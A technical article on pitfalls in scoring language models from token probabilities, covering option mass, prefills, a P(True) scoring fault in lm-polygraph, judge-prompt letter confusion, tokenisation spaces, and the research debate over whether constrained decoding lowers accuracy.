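| Model | Median option mass, no prefill | Median option mass, prefill | Prompts where an answer letter ranked first, no prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000000000000027 | 0.999 | 63 of 64 |
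| Qwen3-8B | 0.000000000000081 | 0.9995 | 61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.000000014 | 0.99999 | 62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0038 | 0.999 | 35 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.00058 | 0.933 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.0000035 | 0.991 | 30 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.00011 | 0.532 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.390 | 0.888 | 46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00026 | 0.994 | 0 |

All nine medians start below one half and end above it. The last column shows that answer letters are only one of the causes. Llama mostly opened with ordinary prose, and Falcon's most probable first token was always a space or a line break.

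A floor of 0.5 is lenient. Falcon passes with the prefill even though about 47% of its probability is still on other tokens. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, studied models' choices in economic games. They flagged any result where the valid answers held less than 0.90 of the probability and excluded it from analyses that needed the full distribution of choices. If the median for each model is typical of its prompts, that rule would exclude all of Falcon's and SmolLM2's prompts.

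Checking whether the top token is a permitted option gives nearly the same result as the 0.5 floor on option mass. Guo and colleagues found that the two checks disagreed on 13 of 1,024 readings. Option mass also measures how far off the model is. SmolLM2, at 0.39, narrowly misses the floor, while Qwen3-4B gives the forecasts almost no probability.

Within the Qwen3 family, the only one with models of different sizes, the median rises steadily as size increases from 4 to 32 billion parameters but remains far below one half. We can't infer a general trend with size from all nine models, because the others also differ in training and tokeniser.

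### Tracing the letters to the quoted instruction

To find out where the stray letters came from, Guo and colleagues deleted only the line "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." from the quoted question. On the four Qwen3 models, the letters almost disappeared and the median option mass rose to 0.99 or more, which was a 370-trillion-fold increase for the 4-billion-parameter model.

Deleting the list of lettered choices but keeping the instruction had much less effect. For the three smaller Qwen3 models, an answer letter still ranked first on 67% to 89% of prompts. So the instruction, rather than the four labelled options, is the main reason a letter ranks first.

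The researchers also replaced the line with unrelated instructions, such as "Translate the passage into French." Qwen3-14B then produced a translation on 31 of 32 prompts, and the two smaller Qwen3 models did so on 21 and 24. If the models had simply tended to answer with letters, this change should have restored the forecasts. The models followed an instruction to summarise far less often, each on at most 6 of 32 prompts. A language model classified these replies, and its labels agreed with the majority of three human readers on 99 of 100.

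The deletion test doesn't explain every model's results. SmolLM2's median rose from 0.39 to 0.58, but Falcon's barely moved. Mistral's fell by half, even though nearly all of its stray letters disappeared. Falcon and Mistral both have a separate problem with a missing space.

### Repairs in the prompt and in the reply

An evaluator can't always delete the quoted instruction, since it may be part of what the model has to judge. Guo and colleagues tried marking the quotation instead. They put the question between BEGIN and END markers and added a request not to answer it, adapted from a prompt that Hwang and colleagues had tested on translation. On Qwen3-4B, 43 of the 64 prompts stayed below the floor with this method, compared with two with the prefill.

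They then tried other changes on eight of the models, leaving out Qwen3-32B:

| Change to the original prompt | Models below the floor, no prefill | Models below the floor, prefill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| A different note for each question | 8 | 0 |
| Questions from MMLU-Pro, most with ten options | 8 | 1 |
| Forecast instruction moved to the system message | 6 | 0 |
| A sentence saying that the letter instruction is for the readers | 8 | 0 |
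| The same sentence, plus one restating the forecasting task | 5 | 0 |
| First rewritten prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Second rewritten prompt | 3 | 1 |

Plain explanation worked better than fencing for some models. With two added sentences, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B reached a median above 0.99. The larger Qwen3-14B stayed at 0.002, so an evaluator who tested the wording only on the smaller models would have wrongly assumed it was safe.

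GPT-6 Astra wrote the two complete rewrites from a description of the task, without knowing about the failure. Both specify that the letter instruction applies to the readers' answers, and both end with the forecast format. They eliminated stray letters on most models, but with the first rewrite a letter still ranked first on 20 of Phi-3's 64 prompts. With each rewrite, three models remained below the floor, mostly because of how they handle spaces. Even a prompt that makes clear which question the model should answer can't correct a fault in how the scorer encodes the options.

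The prefill was the more reliable fix in this comparison. It failed only on Falcon, under the second rewrite and on the MMLU-Pro questions. Cappelletti and colleagues had shown that a prefill makes valid first tokens more common. Here it also moves the scored position past the point where the model would answer the other question.

### Whether the repaired forecasts are any good

High option mass means the scorer is reading the right kind of answer, but that answer could still be bad. Guo and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves on 240 passages. Each model wrote a note of at most 32 words without seeing the question, answered the question from its own note, and forecast whether that answer would be correct.

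They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the forecasts ranked the questions. AUC is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong, and random forecasts score 0.5. They also used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between each forecast and its outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. The last column gives the Brier score from always forecasting the model's actual share of correct answers, which is the best constant forecast.

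| Model | AUC, no prefill | AUC, prefill | Brier, no prefill | Brier, prefill | Brier, best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.628 | 0.4487 | 0.2693 | 0.2222 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.486 | 0.644 | 0.5350 | 0.2463 | 0.2179 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.496 | 0.574 | 0.4409 | 0.2475 | 0.2048 |
| Qwen3 average | 0.493 | 0.615 | 0.4749 | 0.2544 | 0.2150 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.523 | 0.604 | 0.2640 | 0.2522 | 0.2431 |

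Without the prefill, the Qwen3 forecasts contained no detectable information about which questions the model would get right. They were also far too low on average. The scorer returned a forecast of 10 out of 100 for 187 to 236 of the 240 passages, while the models answered about two-thirds or more of the questions correctly.

The prefill raised the average AUC by 0.122, with a 95% interval of 0.045 to 0.199. For Qwen3-14B alone, the gain could be due to chance. The average Brier score is still slightly worse than that of always saying 0.5. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B beat that easy baseline, but no model beats the best constant forecast. The repaired forecasts are therefore somewhat useful for sorting questions into easier and harder ones, but a forecast of 70 doesn't reliably mean a 70% chance.

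The wording of the prefill hardly mattered. The single word "Number:" gave an average AUC of 0.615 on the Qwen3 models, so restating the task wasn't why the longer phrase helped.

Deleting the quoted instruction was less effective. It raised the median option mass above 0.9998 on the same three models, but their average AUC was only 0.565. The two repairs produced almost the same option mass, and only a comparison with the actual outcomes showed that one was better.

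*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) found the same gap between format and quality in a different task. Eleven open models rated depression symptoms from interview transcripts after the prefill "Answer:", and their median option mass ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. Qwen2.5 1.5B had an option mass of 0.99 but a median AUC of 0.59 for identifying people who had screened positive on a questionnaire. Qwen2.5 14B had almost the same option mass and an AUC of 0.85.

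Guo and colleagues also tried taking the forecast from the model's written reply, which avoids the scoring problem. The average AUC over four models was 0.536, lower than the prefill's 0.613. The written forecasts barely varied, so they lost distinctions that the probabilities after the prefill kept. Qwen3-14B, for example, gave 70 on 232 of the 240 passages.

### The same fault in a published library

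The forecasting task is artificial, but Guo and colleagues found a related fault in lm-polygraph, an open-source library for estimating how certain a model is of its answers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the library's methods, P(True). A model answers a question and is then asked, in a second prompt, whether that answer is true. The probability it assigns to the token "True" is the confidence score.

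On MMLU, the second prompt quotes the exam question, including its instruction to reply with only a letter, and then offers "(A) True" and "(B) False". For each of the three smaller Qwen3 models, the most probable first token was an answer letter on 387 to 500 of the 500 questions. Many of these letters were C or D, which are options in the exam question but not in the true-or-false question.

TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, has no lettered options, so the cause there was different. The Qwen3 models usually began with the label "(A" or "(B", as the prompt suggested, but the library looked for the word "True".

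The table gives the average AUC of the three Qwen3 models for telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

| How the confidence score is read | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True", as in the library | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" against "False", renormalised at the same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" against "(B", renormalised at the same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "A" against "B" after the prefill "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |
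| Probability of "True", quoted instruction deleted | 0.587 | 0.731 |

Here, renormalising "True" against "False" worked about as well as the prefill, with no statistically clear difference on either benchmark. On TriviaQA, both beat all fourteen of the library's methods that need only one generated answer. The best of those fourteen methods scored 0.815.

The reason is easiest to see by splitting the library's score into two parts:

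$$\log P(\text{True}) = \log M + \log R$$

$M$ is the combined probability of "True" and "False", and $R$ is the share of it that belongs to "True". Only $R$ reflects the model's confidence in its answer, because $M$ depends on how much probability goes to other tokens. When Qwen3-4B is sure of the answer to an exam question, the answer letter tends to take more of the probability, leaving less for "True". The library therefore gave some correct answers lower confidence scores because the model was more certain of them. On TriviaQA, the library's score for Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.185, so it usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones. Renormalising over "True" and "False" removes $M$ from the score and leaves $R$.

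$M$ sometimes helps. Llama-3-8B put more probability on "True" and "False" when its MMLU answers were correct, and the library's original score reached 0.659, compared with 0.618 after renormalisation and 0.597 with the prefill.

The original forecast scores, however, were already renormalised and were still no better than chance. Low option mass was a warning in both cases, but it didn't show whether the small probability left on the options still contained a useful ranking.

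Other researchers handle this problem differently. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, compare "True" with "False" at the first position on ten open models. They limit their conclusions to that method because first tokens and written answers can differ. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also renormalises, but discards replies if neither word is among the most probable tokens. One method that Smith and Ferrie (2026) test in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* searches the written reply for "True" or "False" and uses the probability at that point. This avoids the problem of an unexpected opening, but the model has to generate a reply.

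A scorer that reads written replies can still mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. OpenCompass, a package for evaluating models, has a grading prompt that tells a judge model to write A if a candidate's answer is correct and B if it is incorrect. The prompt also quotes the exam question with its own lettered options. If the right option is B and the judge answers the exam question instead of grading the candidate, it writes "B", and the software marks the candidate wrong even if its answer was correct.

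Guo and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B as the judge on 500 pairs of a question and a candidate answer. They reordered the options so that the right answer had either the same letter as the wrong verdict or the letter C or D. The judge gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the letters matched and once when the right answer was C or D. In the package's original order, all 1,000 replies counted as valid, so a validity check alone would not have revealed the errors.

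### Missing spaces and options that start alike

Low option mass can also come from a single missing space. G-Eval, a published method for rating summaries, ends its prompt at "Coherence:", where the model is supposed to write a score from 1 to 5. Many models write a space before the digit. On Qwen3-4B, the five bare digits had an option mass of 0.000013.

Adding a space in front of each option gives every summary the same score, whatever its quality, because all five options then start with the same space token. The option mass rises to 0.994, which looks like a fix, but it measures the probability of that space.

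The solution is to put the space at the end of the prompt and score the complete options. Of the models in the main test, Mistral and Falcon needed this space. When Guo and colleagues added it, an answer letter ranked first for Mistral on one prompt instead of 30, even though the quoted instruction was still there.

A spacing fault doesn't necessarily change the answer. In another test, Qwen3-4B answered ordinary multiple-choice questions, and the researchers scored the letters with and without a leading space. The spaced letters had almost no option mass and the bare ones had nearly all of it, but both versions gave the same answer on 96% of questions. *Mind the Gap* found that published studies disagree about which version to score. Very low option mass could therefore come from a harmless spacing choice or from a model answering the wrong question.

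### Six checks

Guo and colleagues recommend six checks before anyone relies on a score from a fixed list of options:

1. Measure the option mass at the position where the scorer reads.
2. Look at the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. A letter is suspicious if the prompt asked for a number.
3. Let the model continue freely from that position and read what it writes.
4. Make sure the options begin with different tokens when they follow the actual prompt, since encoding them separately can give another result.
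5. Inspect the last characters of the final prompt and test whether a space is missing.
6. Try a prefill, repeat the other checks with it, and compare the scores with the outcome they should predict.

The first five checks need no answer key, and a few dozen prompts would have been enough to expose most of the failures described here. The comparison in the last check takes more work, but only it could distinguish the useful repairs from those that merely raised the option mass.

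Most of the checks require an open-weight model or an interface that returns the probabilities of chosen tokens. Without that access, an evaluator can still read the model's free continuation. For Qwen3-4B, that alone would have shown that the model was answering the quoted question first.

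## Whether blocking tokens makes answers worse

Constrained decoding almost guarantees a permitted answer, but since 2024 researchers have disagreed about whether it makes models less accurate. In most of their experiments, the model has to give its reasoning as well as an answer, often in JSON, which is harder than picking one letter from a list. The results still matter for short answers because the software blocks tokens in the same way.

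When researchers test the same prompt with and without blocked tokens, the effect on accuracy depends heavily on how they score correct answers in the wrong format. If they count those answers as wrong, blocking rarely lowers accuracy and often raises it. If they count them as right, blocking usually lowers accuracy a little and sometimes a lot. Making a model answer before it reasons is a separate cause of errors, and an instruction in the prompt can do this as easily as a constraint on the output.

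### The original claim and the reply

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K (school maths problems), Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (tracking who has what after a series of swaps). The researchers compared free-text answers with answers to prompts that asked for a format such as JSON, and with answers produced in "JSON mode", a setting they assumed to work like constrained decoding.

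On the reasoning tasks, JSON mode did worst in most cases and free text usually did best. Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more. On classification, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better, which Tam and colleagues suggested was because limiting the possible answers prevents some errors.

Some of the largest losses in the paper involve no blocking at all. On GSM8K, the researchers compared a free-text prompt with a prompt that only asked for JSON and one that also specified the fields:

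| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON with set fields requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Only the prompt differs between the columns, so the wording of the request must have caused these losses. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so it answered before reasoning.

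Tam and colleagues also tried OpenAI's newer structured output feature, which enforces a schema, on GPT-4o mini. Compared with a plain request for a format, enforcement raised accuracy from 87.2% to 91.7% on GSM8K, from 81.5% to 81.8% on Shuffled Objects and from 84.7% to 86.1% on Last Letter. These gains are no larger than the variation between prompt wordings, but enforcement did not appear to reduce accuracy.

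The company .txt, often written dottxt, replied on 20 November 2024. It had a commercial interest in the result because it offers an interface that constrains model output to a schema, but it published the code for its tests.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected mainly that the prompts were not equivalent. The free-text prompt for Last Letter described the expected format. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. Kurt wrote a clearer JSON prompt with a worked example and ran the same model with and without the constraint. Accuracy on Last Letter rose from 73% to 77% with the constraint. In Kurt's reruns of the other two tasks, accuracy was 77% without structure and 78% with it on GSM8K, and 41% without and 44% with it on Shuffled Objects.

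These results are good evidence that blocking tokens doesn't make answers much worse, but weak evidence that it makes them better. Last Letter had 150 test questions, so a difference of four points is only six questions. Kurt's constraint also required an answer of exactly four letters, which gave the model information about the answer as well as its format.

Kurt then rescored free-text replies that Tam and colleagues had recorded. A strict text search found the right answer in 35% of them, the second model that Tam and colleagues used to read the replies found it in 57%, and a more flexible search found it in 61%. The scores for these same replies differ by more than most of the effects in this dispute.

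*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also found faults in the original study. It reports that two versions of the Shuffled Objects prompt asked for one of "four" choices and then listed seven, and that some of the prompt's worked examples came from an unrelated task. A blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), accepted .txt's criticism of the original study but still concluded that structured output can hurt performance.

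### Asking for a format and enforcing it

To find out whether the request or the enforcement does the damage, an experiment has to test them separately. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did this with six open-weight models. They compared free text, a prompt that requests a format, and the same prompt with constrained decoding. The tasks were competition maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over tasks and formats:

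| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |

On average, the request lowered scores by 4.2 points, and blocking tokens lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues conclude that the prompt is the main cause, which is true of the average. But blocking still accounts for more than a quarter of the average loss, and for about half or more of the loss in the two OLMo models.

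Their scoring is lenient because they searched the text of replies that broke the format for the answer. Blocking raised the share of replies in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the accuracy figures don't reflect this improvement. For an evaluator whose software discards malformed replies, the gain from blocking would far outweigh the 1.6-point loss in accuracy.

Lee and colleagues left out the condition that enforced a format without mentioning it in the prompt, because it produced incoherent output. So a constraint is a poor substitute for an instruction, at least with formats this elaborate.

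The researchers also tested four commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average, whether or not the format was enforced, although only JSON could be enforced for them. GPT-5.4 nano did well when the prompt only requested a format, but enforcing XML cut its maths accuracy by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Enforcing JSON caused no comparable drop. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for structured output only in JSON. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same enforced XML prompt, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano.

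In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from a very similar test of six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500. The first three columns show how often the answer was correct. The last column comes from the paper's main experiment, which uses prompting without enforcement and counts only replies that are both correct and in valid JSON.

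| Model | Plain prompt | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced | JSON requested, correct and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 47.0% |

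Here the request lowered the share of correct answers by at most 5.2 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 9 to 28. Yet the last two columns are almost the same, so the constraint hardly changed the number of answers that were both correct and usable.

One plausible reason is that a model without the constraint can work through the problem in ordinary prose instead of the requested format, which gives a correct answer in an invalid format. With the constraint, the model has to reason inside a JSON field from the first token.

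Scoring errors may also account for part of the measured loss. Lee and colleagues found that automatic matching on MATH-500 missed correct answers inside format markup, which inflated the loss, so they had a language model judge the answers instead. If Reddy and colleagues' scoring had the same problem, their reported loss would be too large.

Reddy and colleagues explain the loss with what they call feasible mass, the total probability of the permitted tokens at a given step. It is the same idea as option mass, applied to every token of the reply. If the feasible mass at step $t$ is $\alpha_t$, blocking changes the distribution at that step by

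$$\log \frac{1}{\alpha_t}$$

and these amounts add up over the reply. A model that would naturally begin with "Ok" may give an opening brace very little probability. The software forces the brace anyway, and the model then has to continue a text that it would rarely have started.

### Eleven models with matched prompts

The most detailed comparison with matched prompts is *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026). It used eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, all with thinking turned off. Ten attempted the tasks, while the largest, Qwen3-32B, only extracted answers from the other models' text.

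The researchers distinguish two kinds of constraint. A format constraint enforces the JSON structure but allows any text in the answer field. A validity constraint also limits the answer, for example to exactly four letters on Last Letter or a non-negative integer on GSM8K. A fixed list of options is a validity constraint in this sense.

They tested three methods. In the first, the model reasons inside a JSON field and then fills in an answer field. In the second, called In-Writing, it reasons in free text and then gives only the answer in JSON. In the third, it reasons in free text and Qwen3-32B extracts the answer. The table breaks down the gains on Last Letter for the first two methods. All figures are accuracies in percent.

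| Model | JSON: no constraint | JSON: format | JSON: format and validity | In-Writing: no constraint | In-Writing: format | In-Writing: format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 60.9 | 61.6 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
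| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 88.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0 | 35.8 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

With In-Writing, the format constraint alone added at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models. The validity constraint added much more, up to 17.4 points for Llama3-8B. It helped the 27-billion-parameter model least, adding one point, but it added 3.9 points for that model on a harder version with eight names.

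The researchers' examples show that the gains come partly from corrected answers and partly from tidier notation. In one reply, the model correctly listed the last letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". Under the four-letter rule, it answered "oyaa". In other cases the rule only removed the spaces from "h e n e" or turned "28.00" into "28", which a more forgiving parser could also have done.

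On GSM8K, the combined constraints raised accuracy for every model under all three methods:

| Model | JSON | In-Writing | Extraction by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6 → 63.4 | 68.8 → 75.8 | 72.9 → 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.0 → 69.9 | 47.1 → 74.9 | 69.0 → 72.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.7 → 77.1 | 78.8 → 82.8 | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3 → 88.3 | 85.8 → 89.7 | 86.0 → 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.8 → 90.6 | 88.2 → 91.8 | 88.7 → 90.6 |
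| Llama3-8B | 42.1 → 71.8 | 74.7 → 77.8 | 76.4 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 → 90.9 | 89.4 → 91.4 | 88.8 → 90.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.0 → 86.7 | 82.9 → 86.7 | 83.6 → 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2 → 91.9 | 90.4 → 93.9 | 91.1 → 92.6 |

The largest jumps come from the scoring rule, not from better arithmetic. Without the constraint, only 0.2% of Gemma2-9B's JSON replies passed the format check, and the rest counted as wrong even if the answer was right. The check also rejected correct JSON inside a Markdown code block, which many programs would accept.

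Larger models were not reliably better at formatting their replies. The next table gives the percentage of replies in the required format on the eight-name version of Last Letter, before and after adding the format constraint.

| Model | JSON | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.7 → 96.2 | 97.4 → 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 99.6 → 99.6 | 67.9 → 99.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97.6 → 99.8 | 99.5 → 99.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 → 100 | 99.7 → 100 |
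| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.8 → 94.0 | 92.1 → 100 |
| Llama3-8B | 0 → 100 | 99.8 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 → 100 | 99.5 → 100 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.4 → 99.3 | 93.1 → 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.4 → 93.8 | 88.7 → 99.9 |

Qwen3-4B formatted every JSON reply correctly without help, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 82.4% of the time. Correctly formatted replies could still contain wrong answers. SmolLM3-3B produced valid JSON 97.6% of the time on this task but got every question wrong.

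The table leaves out the extraction results for Qwen3-32B, which produced the right format at least 99.6% of the time without a constraint and always with one.

### When the model only has to choose a label

A small side experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is closer to the usual multiple-choice case. They told four models to classify film reviews by returning exactly one of two words, "positive" or "negative". They then ran the same prompt with the output limited first to those two words, then to ten alternatives such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing".

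| Model | Instruction only | Limited to the two labels | Limited to the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6% | 89.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.6% | 94.8% | 85.8% |

Limiting the output to the labels named in the prompt changed almost nothing, presumably because the models already obeyed the instruction. Accuracy fell by about 6 to 9 points when the permitted words differed from those in the prompt. An evaluator who uses both methods should therefore match the permitted words exactly to the labels in the prompt, including spelling and capital letters.

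### What the proof establishes

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that blocking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. Take a prompt $x$, a fixed piece of reasoning $R$ and an answer $Y$ made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$. At each step, let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens. The software divides the probability of each permitted token by $Z_t$, so a permitted answer ends up with the probability

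$$P_C(Y \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y \mid x, R)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t}$$

Each $Z_t$ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and so is their product. Dividing by such a number can't make a probability smaller. If the correct answer is on the list, its probability therefore stays the same or rises. It rises whenever the software blocks a token that had nonzero probability at any step on the way to the correct answer.

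The algebra is correct, but the proof assumes that blocking tokens doesn't change the reasoning, so it doesn't cover much of the dispute. That assumption is realistic when blocking starts only after the reasoning ends. When a model reasons inside JSON, the constraint can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that its effect then can't be determined in general. On Last Letter, for example, the constraint cut Qwen3-1.7B's average JSON reply from 192 tokens to 73.

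The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. Under that rule, the JSON method is almost guaranteed not to lower scores when decoding is greedy. If a model's unconstrained reply already fits the format, the most probable token was permitted at every step, so the constraint changes nothing. If the reply doesn't fit, it already counts as wrong, and the constrained reply can't score lower. Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding on GSM8K and Last Letter, so the lack of losses under the JSON method is not informative, though the size of the gains is. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in malformed replies and found a small average loss.

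Finally, the proof is about the chance of drawing the correct answer at random from the model's distribution. Blocking never lowers the probability of a permitted answer, but it can raise the probability of a wrong answer more than that of the correct one.

### When an option is several tokens long

Suppose a survey question allows only the answers "Not at all" and "Mostly". The model gives "Not" a probability of 0.30 as the first token, but follows it with "at all" only a tenth of the time, since it would usually write something like "Not really". It gives "Mostly", a single token, a probability of 0.20. The remaining 0.50 is spread over many other first tokens.

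| | "Not at all" | "Mostly" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability that the rest follows | 0.10 | 1 |
| Probability of the whole option | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Product of the $Z_t$ | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability with step-by-step blocking | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability after renormalising whole options | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Without blocking, the model is almost seven times as likely to write "Mostly" as "Not at all". With blocking, the probability is 0.6 for "Not at all" and 0.4 for "Mostly". The software allows "Not" because it begins a permitted option, and then blocks "really", so all the probability of "Not" goes to "Not at all".

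The proof still holds here. The probability of "Mostly" rose from 0.20 to 0.40, so a random draw is more likely to return it. But greedy decoding with the constraint now returns "Not at all" every time, which is wrong if the correct answer is "Mostly".

Researchers on constrained decoding have described this problem for years. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) says it happens because the software commits to an opening even when the most probable continuations of that opening are errors. *AdapTrack* (2025) aims for blocking that preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two complete valid outputs. In the example, blocking changes that ratio from about 7 to 1 in favour of "Mostly" to 3 to 2 against it.

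*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme case. A rule permits strings of five binary digits, but a string that begins with 0 must continue with only zeros. Of the 17 permitted strings, 16 begin with 1 and the other is 00000. If the model gives all strings equal probability, 00000 should have a probability of 1 in 17. With step-by-step blocking, its probability is 1 in 2, because the model is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the software permits only zeros.

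*GrammarRL* notes that calculating the undistorted distribution is generally impractical for a grammar, because it depends on every possible complete continuation. The calculation is much easier for a short list of options. The evaluator can calculate the probability of each complete option and choose the most probable one, or label the options with single letters so that the choice takes only one token. Listing the options in the prompt should also help, because a model is more likely to complete the phrase "Not at all" if it appears in the prompt.

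### The cost of answering without reasoning

One of Reddy and colleagues' examples asks for $x$ in $3(2x-1) = 81$, and the output format has a single field for the final answer. With constrained decoding, the model answers 27, which is the value of the intermediate step $2x-1$. When it can write a draft first, it gives the correct answer, 14.

The researchers use this example to illustrate distortion from blocking, but it equally illustrates a lack of room to reason, because the model had to give a number before it could write down any steps. An instruction to reply only with the number would create the same problem, as would a prefill, which did worse than free text on MathQA in Cappelletti and colleagues' tests.

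Lee and colleagues found signs of the same cause in replies that did have a field for reasoning. In 71% of about 110,000 comparisons, the structured reply was shorter than the free-text one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the length changed most, in either direction, and least likely when it hardly changed. The pattern was nearly the same with and without blocking, so the format request probably caused it.

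*Thinking Before Constraining* tested a version of In-Writing that switched to constrained decoding as soon as the model produced an opening brace, even if it was still working on the problem. On GSM8K, this version was more than 30% less accurate than one that waited until the model had finished. On classification tasks, the early switch made little difference.

How much worse an answer gets when it is kept short therefore depends on the question. Labelling a film review takes little written reasoning, but a maths problem may need a page of it. Predicting survey responses seems closer to labelling a review, since Ahnert and colleagues got some of their best results from a format that allowed the model to output only its choice.

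### Reasoning first and constraining only the answer

The evaluator can avoid most of this loss of quality by letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. The simplest way is to let the model reply in ordinary text, then send a second request to the same model or another one to put the answer in the required format.

Lee and colleagues found that two passes significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Turning on thinking helped in 43 but hurt in 11. Two passes are safer, but they roughly double the number of tokens.

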